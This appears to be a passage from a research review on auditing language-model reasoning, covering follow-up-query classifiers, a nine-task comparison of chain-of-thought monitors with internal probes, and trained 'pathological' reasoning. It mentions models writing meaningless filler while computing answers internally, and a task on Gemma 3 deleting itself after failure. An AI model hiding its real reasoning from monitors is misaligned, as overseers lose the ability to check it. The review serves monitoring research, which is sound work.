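The score depends heavily on whether both prompts are altered. When the researchers left the neutral prompt alone, Thinking's unadjusted score was 2.15 on single-step sums and only 1.02 on GSM8K, the opposite of what a measure of reasoning should give. When they altered both, it was 1.17 on the sums and 2.37 on GSM8K. The second result is more plausible, but it comes from a model that had just read a false statement that it had finished thinking. Even then, its median reply to the altered neutral prompt on StrategyQA was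 about 1,000 tokens long. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the Thinking model normally behaves, and even weaker evidence of reasoning that it doesn't write down.

### Asking the model follow-up questions

An auditor can also question the model after it has answered. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For each one they recorded the probability that the model would reply "yes". If x is the original question, a the answer and qⱼ a follow-up question, each measurement is

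zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from these probabilities whether the answer was correct. If a service doesn't return probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. In a test with GPT-3.5, using estimates lowered the AUROC by less than two percentage points.

The method was often better at predicting which answers were correct than measures of agreement between repeated answers. For GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, the method's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for self-consistency and 0.55 for semantic entropy. For Llama3-8B on trivia questions, it was 0.95, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that used the model's internal states. But semantic entropy did slightly better for GPT-3.5 on the same trivia questions, and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the method was barely better than chance for all three Llama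 models.

The method can work even when the replies are dishonest or meaningless, because the classifier learns which patterns of reply go with correct answers. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text also gave useful predictions, though usually weaker ones. Sam and colleagues don't claim that the method captures reasoning.

The formula suggests a limit on how well the same classifier could detect deliberation, even if it were trained on answers of known origin from an open model. Each measurement depends only on the question, the answer text and the follow-up. Suppose a model returns "70" twice, once after a long hidden calculation and once as a guess. If the service drops the hidden reasoning before the next turn, the follow-up prompts and the resulting probabilities are identical in both cases, so no classifier could use them to tell the two answers apart.

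A classifier trained this way might still learn which kinds of question a model usually deliberates about, but it could easily learn to recognise difficulty instead. The method is more useful for checking which model a service runs. It distinguished GPT-4o mini's answers from those of three other models with an AUROC of 0.998.

### Can one chain of thought reveal what an experiment shows?

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used nine tasks to compare ways of analysing written reasoning. For most tasks, they found the correct label by running a model many times under controlled conditions. Each method then had to work out that label from a single piece of reasoning, much as a passive monitor would.

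Three tasks are to predict whether a model will soon stop reasoning, whether Gemma 3 will use a command to delete itself after repeated failure, and how confident the model will claim to be when asked. Two concern influence from a user's opinion or a professor's hint. Two more are to judge whether an answer, or the length of the reasoning behind it, is unusual for that question. The last two are to estimate how undecided the model is partway through its reasoning and to choose which sentences to keep in a shortened version.

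The professor task comes closest to separating a shortcut from independent work. Qwen3-32B answered each multiple-choice question 50 times normally and 50 times with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If the note made that option much more common, the researchers labelled the answers that matched it as hint-following. If the note had almost no effect, they labelled the model's usual answer as independent. The professor's option was always correct. In an earlier version it could be wrong, and monitors did very well (AUROC above 0.96) because they could often just check whether the model's answer was correct.

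The test compared GPT-5.2, as the text monitor, with probes that read Qwen's internal states and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Each method's score is the share of hint-following answers it labels correctly, multiplied by the share of independent answers it labels correctly. Random guessing scores 0.25, and labeling every answer as hint-following scores zero.

| Method | Same kind of question as in training | New kind of question |
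|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the reasoning, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The monitor was the best of these on familiar material, but only the probe maintained its performance on the new questions about everyday physical tasks. The exact figures for the new questions are uncertain because there were only 20 of them.

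The labels are also less informative about single answers than they seem. Suppose a model chooses the right option 60% of the time without the hint and 90% with it. The hint clearly has an effect, but two thirds of the answers that match the hint would probably have been the same without it. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this, but no adjustment can identify which answers the hint changed. An "independent" answer might also be recalled, so the task doesn't separate deliberated answers from reflexive ones.

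The monitor did worst at predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within 100 tokens. It predicted a stop almost every time, but Qwen stopped only half the time. Probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 even when trained on other kinds of question. The monitor had access to the same text as the researchers, including a trace in which Qwen checked one answer 13 times without changing it, but the text apparently did little to help it predict when the checking would end.

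In the indecision task, the researchers made the model answer after each sentence and calculated the entropy over the options. An attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions, compared with 25% for the monitor. On unfamiliar kinds of question, both did worse than predicting the average. This task measures when a model settles on an answer, not whether it deliberated.

Probes and word-frequency classifiers beat the text monitors on six of the nine tasks. Ivanova and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them better monitors in general, because the probes and classifiers learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had at most a handful. The results fit the conclusion of *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) that monitoring success depends more on the task and on access to internal states than on whether the model writes its reasoning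 down.

Researchers can get more reliable labels by training models to misuse written reasoning in a known way. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses targeted changes to a model's reasoning to tell apart faults such as writing meaningless filler while computing the answer internally, and checks the method on models trained to have these faults. Because the researchers created the faults, they know what the test should find. But a test that works on these models could miss the same fault in a model that picked it up during ordinary training.
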